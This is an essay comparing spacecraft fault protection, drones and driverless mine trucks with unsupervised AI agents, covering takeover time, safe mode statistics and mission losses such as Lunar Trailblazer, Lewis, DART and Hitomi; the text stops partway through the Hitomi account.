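# Spacecraft, military drones and driverless mine trucks as precedents for AI agents that work without supervision

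## What it means for a machine to work with no one ready to take over

Most automated systems, such as those in airliners, power stations and chemical plants, have a person in reserve. The machine does the routine work, and when it cannot handle something, it stops or sounds an alarm and a person deals with the problem. But some machines work in places or at speeds where nobody can step in. Spacecraft, military drones and driverless mine trucks have all done so for at least part of their working lives, and engineers and accident investigators have spent decades recording what went wrong.

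An AI agent is a program built on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text that can write both prose and computer code. The agent carries out a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or changing files, and it may work for hours while the person who set the task does something else. How useful the older machines are as precedents depends on what they have in common with AI agents. Comparing them first requires a definition of "nobody ready to take over".

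Even the usual arrangement, with an operator ready to take over, has a well-known weakness. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and takes away the daily practice that kept the operator good at them. Asking the operator just to watch does not help much, because after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three technology-dependent fields, reports that three decades later reliability and speed had improved but the ironies remained.

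Bainbridge's operator sat in a control room and could at least reach the controls, but the paper also covers failures that happen too fast for an operator to handle. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes while someone works out what is happening, manual shutdown is enough. If it can fail within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process.

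### Takeover time and time to harm

That advice rests on a comparison between two durations. The *time to harm* runs from the start of a fault to damage that nobody can undo. The *takeover time* is the time a person needs to notice the fault, decide what to do and get a command to the machine. It is a sum:

takeover time = detection + signal travel + decision + command

Detection is the time it takes for the fault to show and for someone to notice it. Signal travel is the time the machine's data take to reach that person. Decision is the time needed to work out what is wrong and choose a remedy. Command is the time it takes for the instruction to reach the machine and for the remedy to take effect. A person can help if these four times add up to less than the time to harm. If the total is larger, the machine is in *unattended operation*, meaning that no one could notice the fault and correct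 it before harm results, however many people are on shift and whoever is nominally in charge.

Spacecraft engineers have long worked with much the same quantities. A draft of NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) defines "time to criticality" as the time a failure's effects take to spread from their origin and irrevocably compromise one of the system's objectives. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, describes a race between those effects and the response to them. It stresses that the time counted includes detection, diagnosis and decision as well as the response itself. The detection mechanisms it describes can include people, even someone looking out of a window.

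It is easy to underestimate how long a person needs to detect a fault and decide what to do. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a growing fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can, so people may notice the fault late. Anyone who hasn't been following the process will then be slow to decide. Operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

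An incident on the International Space Station in 2013 gives some idea of how much work people may have to do when a machine fails, even with excellent staffing. A pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut itself down. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) recount in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* that a flight controller began the restart procedure immediately, but the ground teams took half an hour to realise that the loop was still too cold. The station survived because the fault left people time for a full investigation and repair, which took 12 days of round-the-clock work and ended with a spacewalk.

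### Three cases in numbers

A Mars landing leaves human operators no time to take over. The rover Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, took about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, according to *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* (2021) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the rover for NASA. A radio signal from the rover took 11 minutes 22 seconds to reach Earth that day, NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021) reported. News that the descent had begun therefore arrived more than four minutes after it had ended. Any harm from a fault during the descent would have come within about seven minutes, but a signal to Earth and a command back would have taken 22 minutes 44 seconds, plus the time people needed to notice the fault and decide what to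 do.

Even when Mars is closest to Earth, people would have almost no time to respond to a fault during a landing. The one-way signal time ranges from 3 minutes 2 seconds to 22 minutes 17 seconds, depending on the positions of the planets, according to New Space Economy. At the minimum, a round trip takes just over six minutes, which leaves less than a minute for people to notice the fault and decide what to do, even if it starts at the very top of the atmosphere. Real landings have not come near that minimum. The landing engineer Al Chen told NASA that the one-way time has been around 10 to 15 minutes for many of them, and it was almost 14 minutes when the rover Curiosity landed in 2012, NPR (2012) reported. Engineers therefore load all the landing commands on board in advance.

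At an open-pit mine, a vehicle's speed matters far more than radio delay because the distances are short. A driverless haul truck, which carries ore or waste rock along the mine's roads, covers about 11 metres a second at 40 km/h. If another vehicle pulls out 50 metres ahead, the truck reaches it in four and a half seconds unless it brakes, and braking takes up part of that distance.

In 2014 a truck travelling at about that speed collided with a water cart, a vehicle that wets the mine's roads, in Western Australia. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) quotes the regulator's finding that the truck detected the cart in its path but could not prevent the collision, given its speed and response time. A person in a control room would have had to see the cart on a screen, recognise the danger and send a stop command in an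 interval too short even for the truck's automatic response. In another incident the book describes, a truck lost its grip on an overwatered ramp at 47 km/h and came to rest against a bank of earth nine seconds later.

A controller interviewed at one mine reported looking after 25 trucks on average. If a controller did nothing but check each truck in turn for two seconds, each truck would go 50 seconds between checks and could travel some 550 metres in that time. Alarms shorten that wait considerably, but a person still needs time to understand them.

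Distance doesn't matter for an AI agent, but a person can be even less able to step in in time. Suppose an agent spends four hours reorganising a company's files and at some point issues a command that deletes the wrong folder in half a second. If the person responsible looks at the screen every ten minutes, the deletion will go unseen for five minutes on average, 600 times as long as it took. Constant watching would not save the folder either, because nobody can read a line of code, recognise the mistake and stop it within half a second. Bainbridge's limit on attention also applies over four hours. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on the automation of office work, describes this division of labour, in which agents do the work and a human operator monitors them and may interfere if something goes wrong.

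The agent's case also shows how much the answer depends on the agent's surroundings. If the company keeps a backup of the folder, the deletion is not yet harm in the sense defined above, and the time to harm extends until the backup expires. If the agent has to wait for approval before it deletes anything, a person decides before the time to harm begins, though the agent itself is no more reliable in either case.

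Whether a machine is unattended depends on the fault and the moment, so the same machine can be unattended at one time and not at another. One month after NASA launched the Cassini spacecraft toward Saturn, its propellant tanks were pressurized for the first time and the main pressure regulator leaked. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* cites this as a case where engineers had to redesign a craft's *fault protection* (the onboard software and hardware that detect a fault and respond to it without waiting for a person) after launch. The engineers had time to do this. But during the engine burn that later put Cassini into orbit around Saturn, signals took more than an hour each way, so the spacecraft would have had to handle a similar unexpected fault on its own.

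About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact. McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculate in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* that the disruption lasts about 12 days on average if signals become unreliable within two degrees of the Sun, and anywhere from days to months under other assumptions about the radio band. During that time, a slow fault that ground controllers could normally deal with goes unattended. Operators prepare by putting robotic craft into a planned *safe mode*, which stops non-essential work.

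### The machines and the people around them

No robotic spacecraft, whether probe, orbiter or rover, has flown without human supervision. Large, expert teams supervise them from the ground, but contact is intermittent and delayed. For Curiosity, at least a day passes between the decision to examine a rock and the arrival of the raw data, according to Lab Manager's *A New Virtual Approach to Science in Space*. That is far longer than the signals take to travel.

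On the space station, by contrast, more than 80 specialists on the ground follow the station's data live and can speak to the crew almost instantly. Parisi and colleagues used real incidents from the station and the Apollo missions to estimate how much of that help would remain as the round-trip delay grows. At about 3 seconds, the delay on Apollo, the crew has to do the piloting. At 5 to 10 seconds, ground staff start to lose the ability to catch a mistake as it happens, and at around 10 minutes, all the moment-to-moment decisions probably have to be made on board. The figures above 3 seconds are notional, since no crewed mission has flown with such delays, but they illustrate how help from the ground decreases gradually. With a Mars-length delay, ground staff also would not risk sending commands to a vehicle whose current state they did not know.

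A robotic craft has no crew to take over those decisions, so software has to handle them. *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space* (Frost, 2011) distinguishes automation from autonomy by how a system responds to the unexpected. An automated system follows a script, and in a situation outside the script it stops and "phones home". An autonomous system makes choices and keeps pursuing its objective. Stopping to wait for help is by far the simpler design, but it works only if the machine has a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without causing or suffering harm until help comes. A spacecraft cruising between planets usually has a safe state, but one halfway through the Martian atmosphere does not.

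Driverless haul trucks can normally stop if something goes wrong. They have operated in surface mines for more than ten years. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues count 1,070 worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and cite a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. Nobody sits in the cab. People nearby drive water carts, graders and light vehicles on the same roads, while the people in charge sit in a control room, increasingly one away from the mine.

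*What people and skills are required for a FrontRunner AHS operation?*, a page by the truck manufacturer Komatsu, states that a conventional truck working around the clock needs five operators to cover the shifts, while a single controller per shift supervises an entire driverless fleet. That controller cannot see the state of the road directly and relies on people in the pit to report that a ramp is wet. The trucks always have a supervisor, who can instruct a truck that has stopped and is waiting but cannot help during a slide that lasts nine seconds.

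Military drones carry no crew, but in the early American fleets a pilot on the ground usually flew them. The Predator, the best-known early type, had a pilot and a sensor operator at a ground station, who controlled it by direct radio when it was near and through a satellite when it was far away. Relaying signals through a geostationary satellite adds about a quarter of a second in each direction, plus processing time. That delay is awkward during a landing but tolerable for most of a flight. A pilot watching the instruments could respond to many faults much as a pilot in a cockpit would.

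The aircraft was on its own mainly when the radio connection failed (a *lost link*) and it followed preset instructions, or when a fault developed faster than the pilot could react. Only some of the early drones' accidents therefore involved unattended operation. A Predator crash caused by the pilot misjudging the landing is an ordinary flying accident, even though nobody was aboard.

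## How a spacecraft detects a fault and puts itself into a safe state

A spacecraft between planets may wait hours or days for help from Earth, so its designers must decide before launch which faults it will handle alone. According to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory puts fault protection on board only where a response from the ground is not feasible or practical, or where the fault needs action within a set time. Engineers on the ground handle the other faults, and in both cases they diagnose the failure and return the spacecraft to normal operation.

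For each fault, the rule in effect compares the time operators need to take over with the time the fault takes to cause harm. One of Morgan's examples is a valve that fails to close after Cassini has raised the pressure in its fuel tanks. At Saturn, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived on Earth, so the spacecraft itself has to respond.

Designers look for such faults with a failure modes and effects analysis. They work out how each part could fail and what the failure would do to the rest of the craft and to the mission, then grade the failure by severity. *Reliability Engineering and Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019) describes how heavily the design of the Parker Solar Probe relied on this analysis. The probe is highly autonomous and has to correct its own faults while it is out of contact near the Sun.

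### From a measurement to a response

The basic unit of fault protection is a monitor, a small program that reads a measurement such as a voltage or a temperature and compares it with a preset threshold. One reading beyond the threshold usually only starts a count. If the reading stays beyond the threshold for a set number of consecutive checks, the monitor requests a response, a list of commands engineers wrote in advance. The count, or *persistence filter*, keeps a momentary glitch from triggering the response. It can also give another monitor, closer to the cause, time to act first.

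The Cassini spacecraft had 192 power switches, and cosmic rays occasionally tripped one. In May 2005 a trip briefly cut contact with Earth. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes the monitor that the ground team wrote because nobody could prevent the trips. The monitor checked one switch per second and responded when three consecutive passes found the same switch tripped. If each pass covered all 192 switches, confirmation took between six and ten minutes. Each switch had its own response. For one instrument, the software logged the trip, commanded the switch off and turned on a replacement heater.

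Ten minutes is fast enough for an instrument that is cooling slowly. A tank with rising pressure needs a much shorter count, but a shorter count causes more false alarms. Designers have to make this trade-off separately for every monitor.

Some fault responses have to work while the main computer is down. Cassini drew its electricity from three generators powered by radioactive decay. If one of them short-circuited, the voltage could drop across the whole craft and shut down the main computer, which ran the safe-mode software. The power system had its own fault protection, which isolated all three generators, cut power to non-essential equipment, restored the voltage, turned the essential equipment back on and set a flag for each generator. Once the main computer was running again, a second monitor read the flags, reconnected the generators that still worked and put the craft into safe mode.

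A spacecraft's responses to a fault also escalate. In September 2007 a cosmic ray turned off Cassini's radio amplifier. The amplifier's fault protection ran through three response cycles, which left the spacecraft in safe mode and using its spare amplifier. Responses to software faults escalate too, because a restart helps only if it clears whatever went wrong. NASA guidance on flight software therefore treats all stored data as suspect and expendable once earlier restarts have failed.

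A fault response normally disables itself after its last step, so that a false alarm cannot keep triggering it. The exception is the response to a long silence from Earth, which repeats until a command arrives.

JPL's designers assume that only one fault happens at a time and that any further alarms during the response are symptoms of the first. They usually don't require fault protection to cover design errors, sabotage or operator mistakes, though some operator mistakes still put the spacecraft into safe mode. These large simplifications keep the software's behaviour predictable.

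### What safe mode has to guarantee

Safe mode is the general response to faults that have no specific remedy on board. It must leave the craft generating more power than it uses, at a stable temperature, in a configuration that people on Earth already know, and able to receive commands and send data. To do this, the software turns off non-essential equipment, points the craft in a direction that keeps its temperature safe, and stops the command sequence it was running. A stable temperature protects the hardware and also helps the craft stay in contact with Earth. If the propellant freezes, the craft can no longer turn, and its antenna eventually stops pointing at Earth.

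To stay in contact, the craft switches to a low-gain antenna, which needs less accurate pointing but carries very little data. In safe mode Cassini sent 5 bits per second, so a page of 2,000 characters would take nearly an hour.

Cassini's designers required the craft to be able to keep itself safe for two weeks, which gave people enough time to find the fault and restart the work. Waiting that long was no longer practical at Saturn, where each orbit needed three small course corrections and a long pause could take the craft off its planned tour. In 2003 engineers added another fault response, which switched the craft to its large antenna an hour after safe mode began. This raised the data rate to 1,896 bits per second, enough to send a page of text in about eight seconds.

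A spacecraft can enter safe mode without a diagnosis of the fault, because the same few conditions protect it from a wide range of faults, but leaving safe mode requires one. Engineers may have to compare hundreds of measurements with old data and design documents before they know what to turn back on. In January 1999 Cassini entered safe mode because someone had set a limit in its pointing software too tightly. If the craft had resumed work without a diagnosis, it could have hit the same limit again.

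Some engineers want software to do more of the diagnosis. A JPL research poster calls the current fault protection architecture unsustainable as missions seek more autonomy. It proposes a cheap way to test programs that compare a spacecraft's behaviour with a model of its hardware and trace a fault to a component.

### How often spacecraft enter safe mode

In 2018, Imken and three colleagues published the first statistical analysis of safe mode on interplanetary spacecraft. They collected 240 safe-mode entries by 21 spacecraft from the records of JPL, two other NASA centres and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The earliest of these spacecraft was Galileo, launched towards Jupiter in 1989. In *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, Pujari, Imken and Lightsey then sorted the entries by mission type, phase and cause and built further models from them.

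Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, counts about 180 valid intervals between safe-mode entries and 120 valid recovery times, so there is less usable data than the total suggests. The recorded recovery times tend to be too long because the logs rarely give exact durations. For three Mars landers and one orbiter that failed, the data cover only the cruise, so they include no landings.

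The data set sorts causes into environment, hardware, software, operations and unknown. Cassini's own list, as Morgan gives it up to 2011, has six entries:

| Date | What triggered safe mode |
|---|---|
| March 1998 | A backup star tracker was out of line with the main one |
| January 1999 | A pointing limit was too sensitive |
| May 2001 | Operators left a telemetry setting out of a command sequence |
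| May 2003 | Operators left a pointing instruction out of a command sequence |
| September 2007 | A cosmic ray turned off the radio amplifier |
| November 2010 | A cosmic ray corrupted a command |

None of the six began with a worn-out part, and two were operator errors, which fault protection usually doesn't have to cover. Galileo also had such trouble late in its life. According to the Planetary Data System, NASA's archive of planetary data, it entered safe mode in October 2002 because of a commanding error on the ground while staff were changing its fault protection. A month later, radiation near Jupiter's moon Amalthea upset the computer's timing circuits and put the spacecraft into safe mode again.

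Pujari and colleagues describe the waiting times with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool in reliability engineering. The chance that an event has happened by time *t* is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/θ)^β]

The scale θ is the time by which about 63% of events have happened. The shape β shows how the risk changes over time. If β is below 1, the event becomes less likely on any given day the longer it has not happened, and if β is above 1, it becomes more likely. The table gives the fitted values and means, and the medians they imply.

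| | Time between entries | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Shape β | 0.867 | 1.144 |
| Scale θ | 227.9 days | 59.0 hours |
| Median | 149 days | 43 hours |
| Mean | 245 days | 56 hours |

A trip to Mars takes about 210 days. Dividing 210 by 227.9 gives 0.921, and raising that to the power 0.867 gives 0.932. The chance that an average interplanetary craft enters safe mode at least once before it reaches Mars is therefore 1 − exp(−0.932), or about 61%.

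Missions vary widely around that average. One Mars mission averaged 186 days between entries, while a mission with electric engines averaged 276. Pooling such different craft may explain why the shape parameter is below 1, which Pujari reads as a sign of early trouble that fades. A mixture of trouble-prone and reliable craft would produce the same pattern even if no single craft improved, because the long intervals would come mostly from the reliable ones.

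The analysis also leaves out the time between each craft's last safe-mode entry and the end of its mission, which probably makes entries look somewhat more frequent than they were. It also assumes that one entry does not lead to another, which may not hold. Juno, for example, entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025, the day of its 71st close approach to Jupiter, according to SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025).

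One curve fitted to the recovery times puts about 72% of them under three days. A two-part curve fits better and puts about 5% in a cluster near nine days. Under either curve, Cassini's original two-week allowance would cover more than 99.9% of recoveries.

A spacecraft can lose more working time than the recovery itself takes, because nobody starts on the problem until the next scheduled contact. Pujari and colleagues simulated a six-year Mars mission a million times. They assumed that contact took place every three days and that the craft needed 12 hours to resume normal work after each recovery. In 99.7% of the runs, the craft lost no more than 3.74% of the mission, or about 82 days. More frequent contact would shorten the longest stops but would require more antenna time and staff.

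These figures measure how often spacecraft enter safe mode and how long they stay in it. They can't show how many would have been lost without it, or how often the protective software contributed to a loss, as it later did with the lunar orbiter Lunar Trailblazer.

### When a safe stop still costs something

A coasting spacecraft loses little more than observing time when it enters safe mode, but one with electric engines may go off course. These engines push so gently that they have to run for weeks or months at a time, and safe mode shuts them off. *Bi-Level Optimal Control Framework For Missed-Thrust-Design With First-Order Bounds On Maximum Missed-Thrust-Duration* (2025) calls this interruption a missed thrust event and distinguishes two ways to prepare for it. Planners can choose the best route first and add margin afterwards, or they can account for possible interruptions while searching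 for a route.

Dawn entered safe mode on 11 September 2014, on its way to the dwarf planet Ceres. It had resumed thrusting by 16 September, according to JPL's *Dawn Operating Normally After Safe Mode Triggered* (2014).

Planners have used the safe-mode statistics to estimate how many engine stops to expect. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post by a researcher in the field, simulates a one-year trip from Earth to Venus with the engine meant to run throughout. In that simulation, one stop is the most likely outcome, and two are more likely than none. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) finds that allowing for a single stop covers about 90% of the possible cases on the route it studies.

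Extra margin is not always available. *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) studies craft that need regular thrust to hold an orbit. If the engines fire in short, strong burns, a longer recovery takes more propellant. If the craft has a weak electric engine and is in an orbit between Earth and the Moon, the paper's method finds no workable plan once recovery takes too long. So a craft's safety in safe mode can depend on how fast the people on the ground work.

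### When the craft has to keep going

During some critical events, a spacecraft could not recover from a fault quickly enough. A NASA report defines these events as those that must succeed for the mission to meet its goals. They include landing and orbit insertion, the engine burn that slows a craft enough for a planet's gravity to capture it.

Cassini fired its engine to enter orbit around Saturn in July 2004. If a fault had triggered the ordinary safe mode halfway through the burn, the software would have stopped the command sequence, turned the craft to a safe direction and waited for commands from Earth. Cassini would have had power, a stable temperature and radio contact, but it would have flown past Saturn. Because of the signal delay, nobody on Earth could have restarted the burn in time.

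Cassini's fault protection requirements, which Morgan reproduces, therefore reverse the usual priority. During a critical event the response must ensure that the event finishes on time, and the safety of the craft comes second until it has. How this works depends on whether the fault or its response interferes with the commands the craft is running:

- If neither interferes, the response runs alongside the commands and the work continues.
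- If one does and the work is routine, such as taking pictures, the software cancels the commands and does not restart them. People decide what happens next.
- If one does during a critical event, the commands pause until the response has finished, and then the craft resumes them by itself.

In the last case, the response has to do much more than safe mode does. Safe mode can give up the engine, the instruments and the planned direction of flight. During a burn, NASA's guidance requires the response to automatically restore whatever functions the craft needs to complete the burn, before the chance is gone. That is practical only if the craft carries working spares. Cassini, for example, had two main engines, two main computers and duplicate radio equipment.

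Operators can also turn individual monitors on or off for a particular event. A false alarm that would waste a few days of work during cruise could end the mission if it interrupted the burn during orbit insertion, so a monitor whose response would do that can be worse than no monitor. Turning it off is also risky, because the craft then has no automatic response if the fault occurs.

Cassini entered orbit around Saturn in 2004, but none of its six safe-mode entries up to 2011 happened that year, so they don't show how the special rules would have handled a serious fault during the burn. The larger data set doesn't help either, because it leaves out landings.

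## When the protective software itself caused the loss

Fault protection can restart a spacecraft's computer, shut off its thrusters or turn it in a new direction without anyone's approval. But if it relies on a wrong threshold, setting or measurement, it can do the same things to a healthy spacecraft. In four missions that failed between 1997 and 2025, investigators traced at least part of each failure to software meant to protect the spacecraft.

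### Lunar Trailblazer

Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA orbiter for mapping water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025, and NASA lost contact with it the next day. NASA JPL's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* attributes the loss to solar arrays that did not face the Sun properly, which let the batteries run down. NPR (2026), which put the mission's cost at $72 million, later obtained the review board's findings through a freedom of information request. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) blames the array error in combination with "many erroneous on-board fault management actions". The board judged that the team could have recovered from any one of the faults, given enough time.

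The array error was a wrong sign in a fixed value that safe mode used to work out where to point the arrays. As a result, safe mode, which should have secured the craft's power supply, pointed the arrays 180 degrees away from the Sun and cut off that supply.

Each array turned on a motorised joint, or gimbal. When Lockheed Martin, which built the craft, tested the gimbals on the ground, a positive angle turned each one clockwise, as the design document specified. But the flight commands defined each gimbal's axis in the opposite direction, so a positive angle meant counter-clockwise. Engineers noticed during the test that the two arrays rotated in opposite directions, and closed the issue with a note that the flight software's commands allowed for this.

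An end-to-end test would have run the final software and commands together and checked which way the arrays ended up facing. The project had listed an array test among those it must not skip, but Lockheed Martin did not use the final software and commands for it, and nobody caught the exception. Just before shipping the craft, engineers loaded a new safe-mode configuration and ran a shortened rehearsal, but at that stage of assembly the gimbals could no longer move.

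The second error was in the overvoltage protection, which guards the electronics against too high a voltage. Its threshold was too low, so it responded to harmless voltages. A power specialist had corrected the value before launch, but the correction never reached the final fault protection documents or the software. The board's timeline lists 15 faults and anomalies after launch, and four of them are false alarms from this one threshold. The main steps were these:

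1. The overvoltage protection responded to its first false alarm. What was probably a power reset then restarted the main computer and interrupted contact for about 12 minutes.
2. Safe mode pointed the arrays away from the Sun. Operators found the error and turned them back, but they did not change the setting in permanent memory, so every later reset restored the wrong direction.
3. After a second false alarm, the protection should have stopped the safe-mode commands. Its abort command did not work with the flight software, so the two sets of commands collided and the computer restarted again.
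4. After two more false alarms, the power system reset and cut power to the radio. When the radio came back on, it had the wrong configuration. It sent out a bare carrier signal without data and could not accept commands.

Operators could see that signal for four hours. They had already prepared commands to turn the arrays towards the Sun and files to correct both safe mode and the overvoltage threshold, but could not get them to the craft. On its third restart, the radio finally came up in the right configuration, but within five minutes the battery was too low to power it.

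The operators had time to intervene. A signal takes little more than a second to reach the Moon, and they had found the main faults and chosen the remedies. The only part of the takeover time that remained was getting the command to the machine, and the resets had made that impossible.

A better-prepared team might have recognized the problem sooner. NASA's board found that there was no formal team for handling anomalies and no one clearly in charge once they began. Some staff worked for more than 24 hours at a stretch. When the signal disappeared at about 4:30 a.m. California time, the on-call specialists were not there, and they joined online between about 6 and 8. The board thought that a power specialist looking at the battery's charge before then would have seen a serious problem.

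The board also criticised the fault protection, which engineers had adapted from a design for spacecraft with spare equipment, although Lunar Trailblazer had none. Two separate parts of the software could put the craft into safe mode, and nobody had studied what happened when several command sequences ran at once. Engineers had also used fault management to control faults whose cause they had not found. For example, the power supply had reset itself during ground tests, and the team worked around the problem because they had no time to replace the unit.

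### Lewis

In 1997 NASA lost the Lewis satellite after its operators put it into safe mode and left it there overnight. The company TRW built and operated Lewis, which launched on 23 August into a low temporary orbit. According to NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998), the direct cause of the loss was a flawed safe mode, combined with the operators' decision to rely on it without monitoring the satellite.

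The crew had already had a warning on 25 August, when Lewis was out of contact for two orbits and reappeared with its pointing out of control and 43% of its battery charge gone. They restored it to safe mode, watched it for four hours while the battery recharged, and then stopped work for the night, leaving it unattended for 12 hours. Safe mode was supposed to keep the satellite stable and powered for at least 72 hours without help.

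A solid object can spin steadily about the axis on which it is hardest to turn, or the one on which it is easiest, but not about the axis in between. A book held shut with a rubber band soon starts to tumble if someone throws it into the air spinning about its middle axis. Lewis's flawed safe mode pointed the spacecraft's middle axis at the Sun and relied on the thrusters to hold it there. The only gyroscope in use measured rotation about the other two axes, so the software could not detect a spin about the middle one.

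A small imbalance, perhaps between the thrusters, started such a spin. As the spin began shifting to another axis, the gyroscope detected the motion and the thrusters fired more and more to stop it. The firing triggered a second protection, which turned the thrusters off if they fired for more than 225 milliseconds around any axis within about a minute. Engineers had added it to save fuel and to keep the thrusters from accidentally spinning up the satellite.

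The cut-off disabled the main thrusters, and control passed to the backup computer. The backup thrusters also fired too much, so the cut-off disabled them too. With nothing to control it, the satellite turned until its solar arrays were almost edge-on to the Sun.

When the crew returned, Lewis was spinning about twice a minute and had lost 72% of its battery charge, which rose to 82% by the next contact. Contacts lasted only about five minutes, and under that pressure the crew sent three commands, each to fire a thruster for one second. The second and third had the wrong address, so only the first worked, and nobody heard from Lewis again.

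A night shift would probably have had a chance to save the satellite. Ground stations were available when the final spin began, but the crew was still away. The crew had recovered the satellite from a similar state the day before. TRW had planned a single shift to save money, and NASA's managers on the project learned of this only after the loss.

The operators trusted safe mode because simulations had shown it to be stable for about twice the required 72 hours. TRW had adapted the simulation from one for an earlier spacecraft, TOMS, which pointed a stable axis at the Sun and measured rotation about all three axes. The Lewis version assumed perfectly balanced thrusters and a higher orbit with less air resistance. A hardware test also left out thruster imbalance and lasted only 100 minutes. When engineers added the imbalance to the simulation after the loss, the simulated satellite lost control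 much as the real one had. NASA's board also found that engineers on a commercial satellite with a very similar design had noticed the instability and used more than one gyroscope in its safe mode.

### DART

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005 to test whether one spacecraft could find another in orbit and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. Its target was MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite. The designers gave DART no means of receiving commands, to keep the demonstration fully autonomous. Less than 11 hours into the 24-hour mission, DART collided with MUBLCOM.

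NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the collision to a safeguard in the navigation software. The software kept a running estimate of DART's position and speed and compared it with sensor measurements. If the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and started again with measurements from the main GPS receiver. But the receiver's speed measurement was off by about 0.6 metres a second, an error that adds up to 108 metres in three minutes if left uncorrected. After each reset the estimate drifted away from the measurements again, so the software reset about every three minutes for the rest of the mission.

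The software should have been able to correct the error between resets. How quickly it did so depended on the *gain*, which sets how much weight new measurements get relative to the existing estimate. Engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch and, under schedule pressure, had not tested the change properly. The investigators found that the original gain would have stopped the cycle. Simulations before launch had not exposed the problem because they modeled the receiver's speed measurements as perfect.

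The wrong estimates made DART fire its thrusters far too often and left it without a reliable distance to MUBLCOM. A more accurate sensor would have measured the distance during the final approach, but it began measuring distance only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres. The sensor continued to supply MUBLCOM's direction, so DART steered accurately towards the satellite without being able to measure how far away it was.

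DART also had a collision avoidance system, which came on 83 seconds before impact but used the same faulty navigation data. At the moment of collision, those data showed DART 130 metres from MUBLCOM and moving away at 0.3 metres a second, when DART was actually moving towards MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres a second.

Shortly afterwards, DART began its planned departure because its software had calculated that its fuel was at the lower limit, although about 30% was left. The impact pushed MUBLCOM into a slightly higher orbit and triggered an automatic reset, after which the satellite worked normally.

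Operators had noticed a navigation problem before DART began its close approach, and then saw that it was using too much fuel. They could not intervene because DART could not receive commands. With a command link, they might have called off the approach in time, but 83 seconds would have left them little time to work out what was wrong.

Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation board, told reporters there was "not one single cause", SpaceNews reported. But the board found a gap in the safety analysis that helps explain several of the errors. The designers had considered what would happen if a navigation component stopped working completely, but not if it kept working and gave slightly wrong results.

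### Hitomi

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March, before regular observations began. The satellite was not rotating, but its software calculated that it was. The software's correction set the satellite spinning, and safe mode then sped up the spin until the satellite broke apart. The times below come from JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), which reconstructed several of them from simulations and incomplete data.

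| Japanese time, 26 March | Event |
|---|---|
| About 03:22 | Hitomi finishes turning towards a new target, out of contact with the ground |
| About 04:10 | The star tracker starts supplying data, then drops out |
| About 04:14 | The star tracker is working again, but the software rejects its data |
| 05:49–06:02 | First overseas contact: the satellite points in the wrong direction and has low power |
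| 07:31–07:44 | Second contact: it still points in the wrong direction |
| 09:52–10:04 | Third contact: its reaction wheels are near their limit |
| About 10:06–10:10 | Safe mode begins and the thrusters fire |
| About 10:37 | Parts of the satellite break off |

Hitomi's gyroscopes measured how fast the satellite was turning, with a small, steady error. To correct for this, the software estimated the error by comparing the gyroscope readings with data from a star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's direction from the stars. After each turn, the software restarted the comparison with a setting that gave astronomers more observing time but let the estimate jump briefly to a high value. A few minutes of star tracker data normally brought the estimate down again. This time the star tracker stopped supplying data too soon, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour.

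At that rate, the calculated direction moved one degree away from the true one in under three minutes. To filter out occasional bad readings, the software ignored the star tracker whenever it differed from the calculated direction by more than one degree. So by the time the star tracker recovered, the software was rejecting its correct readings because the calculated direction was wrong.

Reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by spinning the opposite way, then countered the supposed rotation and so set Hitomi turning at about 22 degrees per hour. Its solar panels gradually turned away from the Sun. A Sun sensor could have revealed this, but the software checked for a wrong Sun direction using its own estimate. The project left the sensor out of this check because the sensor measured accurately over a narrower range of angles than Hitomi needed for normal work, so false alarms could have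 interrupted observations.

The wheels kept gaining momentum because the system that normally reduced it needed accurate data on the satellite's direction. At the third contact, their momentum was 112 units, and the limit was 120. They reached the limit soon afterwards, and the software correctly determined that they could no longer control the satellite. It then switched to safe mode, which used thrusters to stop the rotation and find the Sun.

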